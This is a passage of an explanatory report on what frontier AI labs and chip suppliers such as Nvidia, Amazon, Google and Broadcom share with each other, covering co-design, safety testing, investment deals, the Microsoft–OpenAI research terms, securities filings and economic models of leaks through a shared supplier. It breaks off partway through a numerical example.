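# Sharing safety-relevant research between AI labs and chip suppliers: effects on safety and competition

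## What AI labs and chip suppliers tell each other, and why

Frontier AI labs and their chip suppliers share information with each other that neither makes public. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They run those models on specialized processors that a small number of chip suppliers design or sell. Nvidia is the largest supplier, and others include AMD, Broadcom, Google (TPU chips) and Amazon (Trainium chips).

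AI labs and chip suppliers share some safety-relevant research, meaning findings about whether an AI system is safe or secure. The term covers alignment methods (techniques for getting a model to behave as its developers intend), safety test results, and hardware flaws. Much of the rest of what they share concerns capability research, which makes models more powerful or cheaper to train and run. Both kinds of research matter to competitors because one supplier often serves several rival labs, and some suppliers also own shares in labs or train their own models.

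Outsiders see little of what AI labs and chip suppliers tell each other, because chip companies and their customers normally talk under non-disclosure agreements, which limit who may see shared information and what they may do with it. The public learns about these exchanges mostly from press releases, job adverts, engineers' write-ups and the trade press. These sources are good evidence that two companies are talking, but much weaker evidence of what they say.

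### Why chip designers ask about future models

Engineers usually start work on a leading AI processor two or three years before customers run it in bulk, and customers then keep it for several more years. The supplier therefore has to decide how much memory the chip has and how fast it exchanges data with neighboring chips before anyone has trained the models that will run on it. The labs know the most about those models because they are planning them. They also have their own reason to talk to suppliers, since hardware that fits a lab's methods badly makes it more expensive for the lab to answer each user's question.

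A processor may fit a model poorly because it has slightly more or slightly less memory than the model needs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). The remedy is co-design, which means designing a chip together with the models it will run, and it requires the lab and the supplier to exchange plans.

A chip designer can learn a lot about a model's hardware needs from a few figures. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) lists the main dimensions of Ergo, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that Amazon released in December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for any given token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles at one step. At one byte per parameter, an operator needs 1.1 terabytes of memory to hold the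 model, several times what a leading processor offers, so the links between chips matter a great deal. Producing one token means reading about 55 gigabytes, so the chips must read about 11 terabytes every second to give a single user 200 tokens a second. Ergo's attention layers draw on earlier text, but three in four of them use only recent text, so the memory that a long conversation takes up keeps growing in only a quarter of the layers.

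Amazon published these numbers because Ergo is open. A lab with a closed model guards such numbers, since a competitor could use them to estimate what the model costs to run and to guess at the methods behind it. Co-design is difficult mainly because these are also the figures a chip designer most needs.

Labs may need to share fewer long-range forecasts with chip suppliers as chips take less time to develop. In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. OpenAI said the chip was built around its own vision of where inference is going and took nine months to go from design to production, with OpenAI's models speeding up the work. A lab that waits nine months for a chip has to explain its current work quickly and in detail, but it need not tell its supplier what it expects to be doing in three years.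 OpenAI plans several generations of the chip, so these exchanges will continue.

Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it would design a processor and its future models together, and SiliconANGLE reported that the company was assembling an in-house team to do this. That should keep more of Anthropic's plans within the company. It will still need a manufacturer, and Samsung is reportedly a candidate.

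How much a lab reveals probably also depends on whether it wants the chip for training or inference. Chen and Patel (2026) write in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that model designs change slowly in inference, whereas researchers who are training models try many variants and need hardware and software that can handle all of them. If that is right, a supplier competing for training work has more reason to ask about unfinished research than one whose chips only run finished models.

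### Four kinds of shared information

AI labs and chip suppliers share four kinds of information: plans for future models and workloads, hardware faults and security flaws, safety methods and test results, and product plans, which suppliers share with labs.

The clearest example of sharing plans about future models is the partnership that Anthropic (2025) announced with Nvidia and Microsoft. Engineers at Anthropic and Nvidia would adapt Anthropic's models to Nvidia's hardware and work on "optimizing future NVIDIA architectures for Anthropic workloads". A workload is the mix of computing jobs that a customer runs. Nvidia can hardly tune a future chip to Anthropic's workloads without learning something about what Anthropic expects to run on it. How much it learns depends on whether the lab only hands over a test program that imitates the pattern of its computing or explains the research that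 produces the pattern. Nvidia has a similar arrangement with Safe Superintelligence, a lab whose "unique insights into the future of AI" are to inform Nvidia's current and future platforms (Nvidia, 2026).

Reports of faults can be much narrower. In August 2025 Anthropic changed the code that its model Claude uses to pick the next token, and the change exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs, the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip. An operation that should have found the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones. Anthropic's engineers explained in a public postmortem the following month that they wrote a short program that reproduced the failure and gave it to Google's compiler team. Google needed only the failing operation, not Claude itself. The same logic applies to flaws in the silicon and to security holes, which the customer often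 finds first but only the supplier can repair.

Exchanges of safety methods and test results are the hardest kind to document. The best recent example involves Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers but is not a frontier lab. In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance on the risks that businesses take on with open-weight models, and Nvidia and its partners released a set of tests, Model Risk Bench, to measure them. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes how the company wrote tests for the risks that had no public test, ran them on Nvidia's Nemotron models and then retrained the models to do better. Each test pairs a request that the model should refuse with a similar one that it should carry out, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. In an example from Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron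 at the Model Layer* (2026), the model should summarize public reporting on a chemical plant accident for an analyst at a defense agency, but should not explain how to cause one.

Scale sells this retraining as a service, so its account of the results is also an advertisement. The more important limitation is that Nvidia received these safety results as a model developer, and none of them concern chip design. There are far fewer public examples of a frontier lab giving its own alignment methods to a chip supplier.

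Suppliers also tell labs about chips they have not yet released. A lab that knows two years ahead how much memory the next chip will have can plan a model to use it. When Anthropic signed with Nvidia in November 2025, part of its commitment was for Vera Rubin, a generation of systems that Nvidia had not yet begun to ship. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has made a similar commitment. Nvidia says the partnership's aims include designing training and serving systems for its architectures, which engineers cannot do without the specifications. People also pay for news of unreleased chips. Xie and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described a new low-latency version of Trainium to paying subscribers in early October 2026, about two months before Amazon presented it. A lab that learns about a chip before its rivals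 gets a head start, so a supplier can affect competition between labs even if it never shares one lab's information with another.

### Where safety and capability research overlap

A rule of sharing safety research freely and keeping capability research secret is hard for a lab to apply, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of the method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They were partly concerned with alignment. Many goals are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a formula, and a system that pursues a badly written formula may do something its designers never wanted. So the researchers had people compare pairs of short clips of a system's behavior and say which was better. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those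 choices. It gives each behavior a score r and estimates the probability that a person prefers A to B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives A about an 88% chance of being preferred. Finally, the researchers trained the original system to earn high scores. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had described with a satisfactory formula.

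By 2019 OpenAI was using human feedback to train language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarizing text. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The result was relevant to alignment research because it showed that human feedback could make a model follow its users' intentions. It also had commercial implications, since a customer might be happier with a model less than a hundredth of the size. OpenAI used the same approach to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and the commercial race in chatbots followed.

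People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether this was a good trade. Critics say the method made language models profitable sooner, which sped up a race and left less time for safety work. Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay. He thought it had a modest effect on the pace of progress, and argued that holding back the technique would have hidden what models could already do and led to a more sudden jump later. Much of the disagreement depends on an untestable question, whether other companies would soon have found the same commercial use anyway.

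Reinforcement learning requires rollouts, in which the model produces a large number of attempts for the training process to score. Anthropic runs rollouts on two generations of Trainium, according to Chen and Patel. Rollouts that train a model to be honest place much the same demands on a chip as rollouts that train it to write software. If a lab asks its supplier for hardware that handles honesty training well, that hardware will also handle software training well, both for the lab and for every other customer who buys the chip.

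Work on chip design also has both safety and commercial benefits. A job posting that SiliconANGLE found describes Anthropic's plan to build simulations in which Claude learns to test new chip designs, with an emphasis on checking them under every combination of operating conditions. Such checks catch flaws before they reach a data center and let a company produce faster chips sooner.

The degree of overlap varies, though. A bug report about one faulty operation gives a competitor almost nothing to build on. A method for training models on human preferences turned out to be very valuable, and its inventors could not easily have known that in 2017.

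### Supplier, investor and competitor at once

Nvidia sells processors to most of the leading labs and has invested in several of its customers. Anthropic said Nvidia had committed to invest up to $10 billion in it. Nvidia has also invested in Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence.

Nvidia also trains models, under the name Nemotron. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra of June 2026 scored 47.7 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. That score suggests Nemotron is no great threat to the frontier labs, although Nvidia plans to release the first of a new generation, Nemotron 4, in early 2027. Nvidia's conflict of interest with those labs comes from its chip sales. Companies that run open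 models on their own machines have no TPU or Trainium program to turn to, as Tom's Hardware notes, which makes them natural buyers of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia therefore gains when good models are cheap and widely available, which works against labs that sell access to closed models.

Nvidia is now building a safety team too, according to job listings from late July 2026 described in The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team*. The listings cover four roles: a distinguished engineer as "founding technical leader", a security research engineer, an evaluation engineer and a senior manager. The team will vet AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) before deployment and build tools that patch software flaws. Nvidia did not comment, so its motives have to be inferred, but The Next Web makes a reasonable case that they are commercial. Businesses will not give an agent access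 to sensitive data unless they trust it, and every agent they do trust needs chips. In late September Nvidia released software designed to prevent the kind of security incident that AI firms had revealed in the preceding months, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026). So a lab's disclosure about safety can become a supplier's product fairly soon, which benefits Nvidia and may well improve safety.

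The US government already treats Nvidia as a developer of models. In September 2026, Nvidia signed the same voluntary White House safety accord as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until December 31 to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor, with no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

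Amazon has moved closer to direct competition with Anthropic, its best-known chip customer. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and a year later it was still, in Anthropic's words, the lab's "primary cloud provider and training partner". In December 2025, Amazon put its model developers and chip designers into one organization under Peter DeSantis, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). In a message to staff that Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy cited the advantages of optimizing across models, chips and cloud software. The message doesn't mention information firewalls, the internal rules that keep one customer's secrets from staff who compete with that customer, but a reorganization memo would not normally cover them. Ergo followed a year later, and *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried,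 2026) presents it as a bid for businesses that want far cheaper AI.

Xie and colleagues report that Amazon, which has so far only rented out its chips through its cloud service, also intends to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Any rival that can afford the chips could then benefit from whatever Anthropic's engineers have taught Amazon about making Trainium work well. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge that one company paid for helps another.

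Of the chip suppliers, Google competes most directly with Anthropic because its Gemini models rival Claude. Yet Google also owns part of Anthropic, which announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Broadcom doesn't train frontier models, but it has helped Google develop the TPU for years and now builds Jalapeño with OpenAI, so its engineers work on the hardware plans of two competing labs.

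These arrangements are not evidence that a supplier has passed one customer's secrets to another, and the risk of being caught and losing the customer deters suppliers from doing so. But a lab that tells Google or Amazon about its research is also telling a shareholder and a competitor. This raises the questions of whether sharing safety-relevant research with chip suppliers makes AI systems safer, and whether it moves knowledge or power from one competitor to another.

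## What published agreements reveal about access to research

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Nvidia said it had entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Chip suppliers often invest in AI labs, but they seldom state so plainly that they have seen a lab's unpublished work.

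At least part of that work concerns safety. SSI's only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence, and the announcement described its research as a new route to "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". A lab that pursues capability and alignment through the same research would struggle to show a supplier its work on one without also revealing its work on the other.

### What Nvidia may have seen

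Nvidia's money and its new Vera Rubin systems should together give SSI about ten times its previous computing power. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the lab as expecting this within 12 months. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) put it at $5 billion, citing one person briefed on the deal, and Bloomberg had already reported the same amount. Nvidia also won over a customer from a competing chip supplier, since SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

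Nvidia already owned shares in SSI. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Nvidia and Google's parent company had invested. That same week, Google's cloud business announced it would sell SSI access to TPUs. If Nvidia's access in 2026 was as rare as it said, owning shares was probably not enough to see the research a year earlier. Google was both a shareholder and SSI's main chip supplier during that time, and nobody has said publicly whether it saw anything comparable.

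Nvidia did not say what SSI showed it, which of its employees saw it, or how they may use what they learned. A presentation to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a few investment staff would be very different from letting researchers who train Nvidia's own Nemotron models read a description of the method. The companies almost certainly signed a non-disclosure agreement, but the announcement doesn't mention one. It also doesn't specify whether the access ended when Nvidia decided to invest.

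An investor can learn whether research is promising without learning how it works. Labs commonly test a new training method by training models of several sizes and plotting how their errors fall as the amount of computing grows, and a lab could show an investor that curve without disclosing the method. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing used in training. Ten times the computing therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. If a new method had an exponent of −0.07 instead, the same increase would cut the loss by about 15%.

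SSI said in July that its research had become "worth scaling", the sort of conclusion such a curve would support. But SSI could also have shown Nvidia a working model, a written account of the method or the code. Sutskever has said publicly that the research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", but outsiders can infer very little from that.

Nvidia had a good reason to ask for more than a curve. Dina notes that SSI has no product and no revenue, so its research is most of what an investor is paying for. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has the information without having paid. Non-disclosure agreements ease this problem by letting the buyer look before it pays. They work less well for general ideas than for documents, because an engineer who has learned that a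 certain approach works can't easily forget it.

Two people told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks. That was enough time for a serious technical review, though perhaps not a long one. Public announcements are a poor guide to how often labs show their research to potential investors, because companies have no reason to announce reviews that end without an investment. Other suppliers may have looked at SSI's research and declined to invest, and other labs may have shown investors their work without mentioning it publicly.

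Nvidia looked at a lab's research, judged it favorably and then helped the lab obtain ten times as much computing power. What Nvidia learned has therefore already affected competition, even if it never tells anyone else. A lab that refuses to show its research to a supplier might find it harder to get the same help.

### What other labs and suppliers have promised each other

Most other agreements say more about the computing power involved than about the exchange of research. The table below compares what the companies announced.

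| Companies and date | Technical work they announced | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon, November 2024 | Anthropic helps develop future Trainium chips and writes software that controls them directly | Amazon in Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Nvidia, September 2025 | The two coordinate plans for OpenAI's software and Nvidia's hardware | Nvidia in OpenAI (planned) |
| OpenAI and AMD, October 2025 | The two share expertise to improve both companies' product plans | OpenAI may acquire AMD shares |
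| OpenAI and Broadcom, October 2025 | OpenAI designs chips that Broadcom helps develop and deploy | None announced |
| Anthropic and Google, October 2025 | None beyond the supply of chips and cloud services | Google already owned part of Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, November 2025 | Nvidia and Anthropic adapt their chips and models to each other | Nvidia and Microsoft in Anthropic |
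| Thinking Machines and Nvidia, March 2026 | The two design training and serving systems for Nvidia chips | Nvidia in Thinking Machines |
| SSI and Nvidia, July 2026 | The two work on Nvidia's current and future platforms | Nvidia in SSI |

The companies mention no confidentiality rules or information firewalls in these announcements, and they don't promise to work only with each other. Amazon was Anthropic's "primary" training partner and Nvidia was to be a "preferred" partner of OpenAI, wording that allows for other partners. When Anthropic announced its purchase of Google's TPUs, it said that using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia was part of its strategy.

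We can infer little from the absence of confidentiality rules from the announcements, since companies rarely describe them in press releases. The lack of exclusivity is more informative. Within a year, Nvidia announced joint technical work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines and SSI, all of which hope to build the most capable AI models. Nvidia sells much the same chips to all four, so its designers have to weigh what each lab tells them and settle on one design. They can do this without passing information between labs, but each lab's plans may still influence the hardware the others receive.

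Anthropic's November 2024 announcement with Amazon was unusually specific about the work involved. Anthropic's engineers were writing kernels, small programs that control how a chip performs a particular operation, and improving Neuron, Amazon's software for running models on its Trainium chips. Anthropic may keep its kernels to itself, but improvements to Neuron can help any Trainium customer, including OpenAI, which agreed in February 2026 to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Anthropic presumably accepted that other customers could benefit when it offered to help, because widely used software also gets more testing and more attention from Amazon.

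In most of these deals the supplier owns part of the lab, but OpenAI's agreement with AMD may give the lab a stake in the supplier. The companies plan to deploy six gigawatts of AMD processors, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as the two reach a series of deployment, technical and share-price targets. As a shareholder, OpenAI would gain when AMD sells more chips to anyone, including OpenAI's competitors, so it has less reason to object if AMD uses what it learned from OpenAI to improve chips for everyone.

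OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covers ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs itself. OpenAI said this would let it build "what it's learned from developing frontier models" into the hardware. Broadcom's engineers need a detailed design to turn it into a working chip, so they see some of those lessons applied in the design, but they may not see the research behind them. For instance, OpenAI might give a chip more memory to support larger models, longer conversations or more users at once, and the engineers couldn't tell which from that choice alone.

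A purchase agreement can also lead to technical exchange that the companies never announced. Anthropic and Google did not promise any joint engineering in October 2025, but Anthropic had helped Google track down the TPU compiler bug only weeks earlier. Anthropic's use of Google's chips has grown a great deal since then. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes agreements for five gigawatts of new TPU capacity through Google and Broadcom, and for up to five gigawatts from Amazon. Companies that run chips on this scale are bound to find faults that they need to discuss with the supplier.

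Press releases are more reliable about plans to cooperate than about the results. Nvidia's release about SSI carries a standard legal warning that the partnership may not turn out as expected. Nvidia's announcement with Thinking Machines sets a target of early 2027 for deploying at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, but no comparable target for the joint design work. Outsiders can eventually check whether the systems arrived, but it is much harder for them to find out whether the engineers learned anything useful from each other.

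### How OpenAI and Microsoft define research

The most detailed public terms on access to research come from OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, rents it computing power, and designs its own AI chip, Maia. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company afterward, and the two companies published a summary of their new agreement, *The Next Chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI Partnership*.

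The summary divides OpenAI's intellectual property into categories with different expiry dates. It defines research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Research also includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or for research. Microsoft's rights to this research would last until the end of 2030 or until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first.

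Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies also listed several things that do not count as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them for longer. These include a model's architecture and weights (its overall design and trained parameters), the code for running it, the code for fine-tuning it (further training for a particular purpose) and intellectual property related to data center hardware and software. Microsoft gets no rights to OpenAI's consumer devices.

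OpenAI agreed to share its finished technology for longer than the knowledge of how to make it, which suggests that it considers the methods more dangerous in a competitor's hands. A competitor with a model's weights and the code to run it can use the model and sell access to it, while knowing the methods would let it try to build the next one.

The published terms have no separate category for safety research. A secret technique for making models honest would be a confidential method used to develop them, so on a plain reading it counts as research. The code that applies the technique to a finished model could count as fine-tuning code, which is not research under the terms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would be split between the two categories in the same way. Microsoft might then keep the right to use the code after losing the right to the unpublished research that explains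 why it works.

The expiry date could also create a safety problem. If the panel had confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have lost its right to new research methods, including alignment methods, while keeping the right to use the resulting models for another four years. It would have been running very capable systems with less right to know how OpenAI made them safe. OpenAI could still have chosen to share that information, and the "safety guardrails" might have required it to, but the published summary doesn't explain what the guardrails are.

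The agreement also lets Microsoft pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within limits on computing power. The companies said these limits were well above the scale of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Published limits of this kind are rare, and this one is fairly loose, but it shows that a lab can give a partner access to its technology and still restrict how the partner competes with the lab.

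A contractual right to research does not guarantee access to it. In October 2024, The New York Times reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying* that a senior Microsoft executive had complained to OpenAI staff that they were slow to share new technology. The article also reported that OpenAI employees were angry that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important software without following the procedures the companies had agreed on. These accounts came from unnamed people and concern the earlier agreement, but they are more informative than most official announcements because they suggest that the companies had rules for access and that each thought the other was not keeping to the arrangement.

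Microsoft can also use OpenAI's work on chips. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, chief executive Satya Nadella said Microsoft had access to all of it except consumer hardware. He said Microsoft would first build what OpenAI had designed for its own use and then extend it. This fits the October terms, which do not count data center hardware as research.

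Microsoft, an OpenAI investor that designs its own chips, has the legal right to use OpenAI's hardware ideas in its products. It also sells computing to OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic, which agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of it. If Microsoft puts OpenAI's ideas into machines that Anthropic later rents, OpenAI will have helped a competitor without anyone breaching an agreement. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility means that a lab that wants to protect its hardware plans has to consider its investors' rights as well as its chip supplier's.

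OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, which makes it easier for OpenAI to offer the same technology to other suppliers. The companies' short published summary leaves unclear what happened to Microsoft's separate rights to research.

### What securities filings add

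US law requires companies to disclose certain contracts when they sell shares to the public, whereas they can choose what to put in a press release. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and had amended its registration statement three times by November 17. These filings gave outsiders their first look at some of its agreements with suppliers.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the 33 documents that Anthropic attached to the original filing. They include five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and a chip lease. Under one of these, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash as rent for its equipment. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the price of each group of chips. The rules allow this for information that a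 company treats as private or confidential and that is not material, meaning that it would not matter much to a reasonable investor.

Rijo's inventory also includes office leases, a donation-matching plan and the rules for employee shares, but no joint engineering agreement. That absence isn't especially suspicious, because companies generally don't have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the business depends heavily on them. An agreement about who may see a chip design would often count as ordinary. The chip lease and the financing agreements may well have confidentiality clauses, since most large commercial contracts do.

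Rijo also describes a class of Anthropic employee stock that holders lose if they go to work for a competitor. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters. Losing them would do little to stop an engineer from taking knowledge of Anthropic's methods to a competitor.

The suppliers' filings are often vaguer still. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with documents that its suppliers, investors and data center hosts filed in 2026. It found 18 relationships, but only four were named by both sides, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data center company Nscale. Google's parent company describes a $20 billion commitment to "a private company". Broadcom named Anthropic in an April filing but calls it "our customer" in its quarterly report, and SpaceX,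 which also trains the competing Grok models, calls it "Customer B".

Cape Fear Advisors found that companies were more likely to name Anthropic when its business was large compared with their own revenue. All four companies for which a year of the contract was worth 39% or more of revenue named it somewhere. Google's parent (about 4%) and Microsoft (about 2%) did not, although Amazon (1.5%) did. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the purpose of securities rules, which is to protect investors from financial surprises. A supplier can look at a lab's alignment research without any payment between them, and that alone would not require either company to tell its shareholders.

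Securities filings provide good evidence about money and ownership but very little about access to research. Regulators who can demand unredacted contracts can learn more about this access, and the US Federal Trade Commission has used that power to study several AI partnerships.

### How investment gives suppliers access

The filings do show how closely investment and supply are connected. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft $269 billion for computing, and all three own part of Anthropic, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). According to Cape Fear Advisors, by the end of September Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon.

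These stakes bring less formal power than their size suggests. Anthropic issues non-voting shares to most of its "strategic business partners", and the agreements cap Amazon's holding at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Large investors in private companies usually receive regular financial reports and a limited right to inspect the company's records. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement, which many American startups adapt, lets a company withhold trade secrets and deny these rights to competitors. The rights normally end when the company goes public. An investor who wants to see research therefore usually needs a separate arrangement, or needs to ask before investing, as Nvidia seems to have done with SSI.

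Financing terms can reveal business information even when they don't cover research. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, and some of Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity is in place. Both investors then need to know whether Anthropic has met the conditions. Revenue and capacity are competitively sensitive information, meaning facts that could weaken competition if rivals learned them, and both investors are also Anthropic's rivals. Revenue will be less of a concern once Anthropic is a public company, because it will have to publish its revenue every quarter. Capacity will still be sensitive, because a rival that knows when a lab's new chips will arrive can reasonably guess when the lab will train its next large model.

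Owning part of a lab also gives a supplier a reason to protect the lab's secrets. Suppose Amazon held the full 12% of Anthropic that its agreement allows, and a leak of Anthropic's research reduced the lab's value by $10 billion. Amazon would lose $1.2 billion on its shares. It would still gain overall if using the research earned its own AI business more than that, before counting lawsuits, damage to its reputation and lost orders.

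Long contracts may weaken a lab's threat to take its orders elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) treats it as a financial risk that Anthropic has promised to pay for computing for years while its own customers can leave at any time. This commitment also makes it harder for Anthropic to protect its research. If it suspected that a supplier had misused its plans, it would have to keep paying unless it could prove a breach that allowed it to end the contract. It could still give its next large order to one of its other suppliers, and the risk of losing that order is probably a supplier's main reason to be careful.

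## Economic models of secrets leaking through a shared supplier

The risk of losing a lab's next order deters a chip supplier from leaking the lab's secrets only if the lab can tell that something has leaked. Often it can't, because a rival can learn a secret without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement. For example, if a lab tells its supplier that its next models will need far more memory, the supplier may raise the price of its highest-memory chips or put more memory into the next chip it sells to everyone. A supplier that trains its own models may also rethink its research plans. Other labs can see the prices, the specifications and the competing model, and work out part of the reason for them.

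Economists have studied such leaks since at least the early 2000s, mostly in supply chains of manufacturers and retailers. In their models, each company maximizes its profit and anticipates what the others will do. These models show when companies stop sharing and who loses as a result, but not how often secrets leak.

### Prices and orders that reveal plans

*Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (Li, 2002) models one manufacturer that sells to many competing retailers. Each retailer has private information about demand or its own costs and decides whether to share it with the manufacturer. The retailers then choose how much to sell, and the more they sell in total, the lower the price consumers pay.

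Sharing has a direct effect, because the manufacturer acts on what it learns. If it hears that demand will be strong, it can charge more. Sharing also has a "leakage effect", in which the other retailers infer from the manufacturer's behavior that demand is strong and sell more themselves, taking business from the retailer that shared.

Li found that leakage discourages retailers from sharing information about demand but encourages them to share information about their costs. A retailer with low costs wants its competitors to know this, because they will expect it to sell a lot and will sell less themselves. By the same reasoning, a lab that expects demand to boom should keep quiet about it, while a lab that has found a way to run its models cheaply might be happy for rivals to know this, as long as they don't learn the method.

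A supplier may have to offer its customers something in return for information they won't volunteer. *Vertical information exchange in a supply chain with duopoly retailers* (Zhang, 2002) found that two competing retailers would share nothing with their manufacturer voluntarily, even though complete sharing could leave everyone better off. A chip supplier could offer a lab a discount, early access to new chips or an investment.

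Orders can also reveal plans. *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* (Anand and Goyal, 2009) models two competing firms that buy from the same supplier, only one of which knows how strong demand will be. If the supplier tells the uninformed firm about a large order, that firm can infer that demand is strong and order more, which benefits the supplier. The informed firm may therefore distort its orders to hide what it knows. In the extreme case, it orders the same amount whatever demand it expects, and sometimes runs short.

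This extreme case is the weakest part of the analysis. Tian and Jiang (2017) published a comment that found errors in the paper and showed that every outcome in which orders reveal nothing fails the test Anand and Goyal had used to rule out implausible beliefs. Such outcomes can be defended only with a different test. The comment does not affect the more basic point that an order carries information about the buyer's expectations. This point applies to chips, where the size and timing of an order hint at a lab's training plans.

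How a lab pays its supplier also affects the supplier's incentive to leak. A supplier that earns a fixed price per unit gains from almost anything that makes a second customer order more. Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang (2013) showed in *Revenue Sharing and Information Leakage in a Supply Chain* that a supplier has less incentive to leak if it receives a share of its customers' revenue instead, because it then loses money when competition pushes prices down. Owning shares in a lab gives a supplier the same reason to protect that lab's secrets, but it can put other labs' secrets at greater risk.

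### When fear of a leak is enough

The most relevant model for AI labs is in *Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2015). It has two suppliers and two competing customers. Each customer decides whether to invest in an innovation, and then needs help from one of the suppliers to use it. No contract can fully specify the quality of this help, which includes how well the supplier protects the customer's information.

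In a model by Allain and colleagues, independent suppliers have nothing to gain by misusing what they learn, so they compete on price and each customer keeps the full return on its innovation. If one supplier merges with one customer, the merged supplier gains by passing the other customer's idea to its own division. The outside customer expects this and prefers the independent supplier, which can charge more because its only competitor has become untrustworthy. The outside customer may not invest at all because it expects to pay this higher price. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

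Putting illustrative numbers into the model's formulas shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Google is the merged supplier, and that it and an outside lab each have a 50% chance of making a discovery. A company earns 100 if it alone has the discovery and 20 if both have it. With independent suppliers, the outside lab has a 25% chance of earning 100 and a 25% chance of earning 20, so its expected return is 30.

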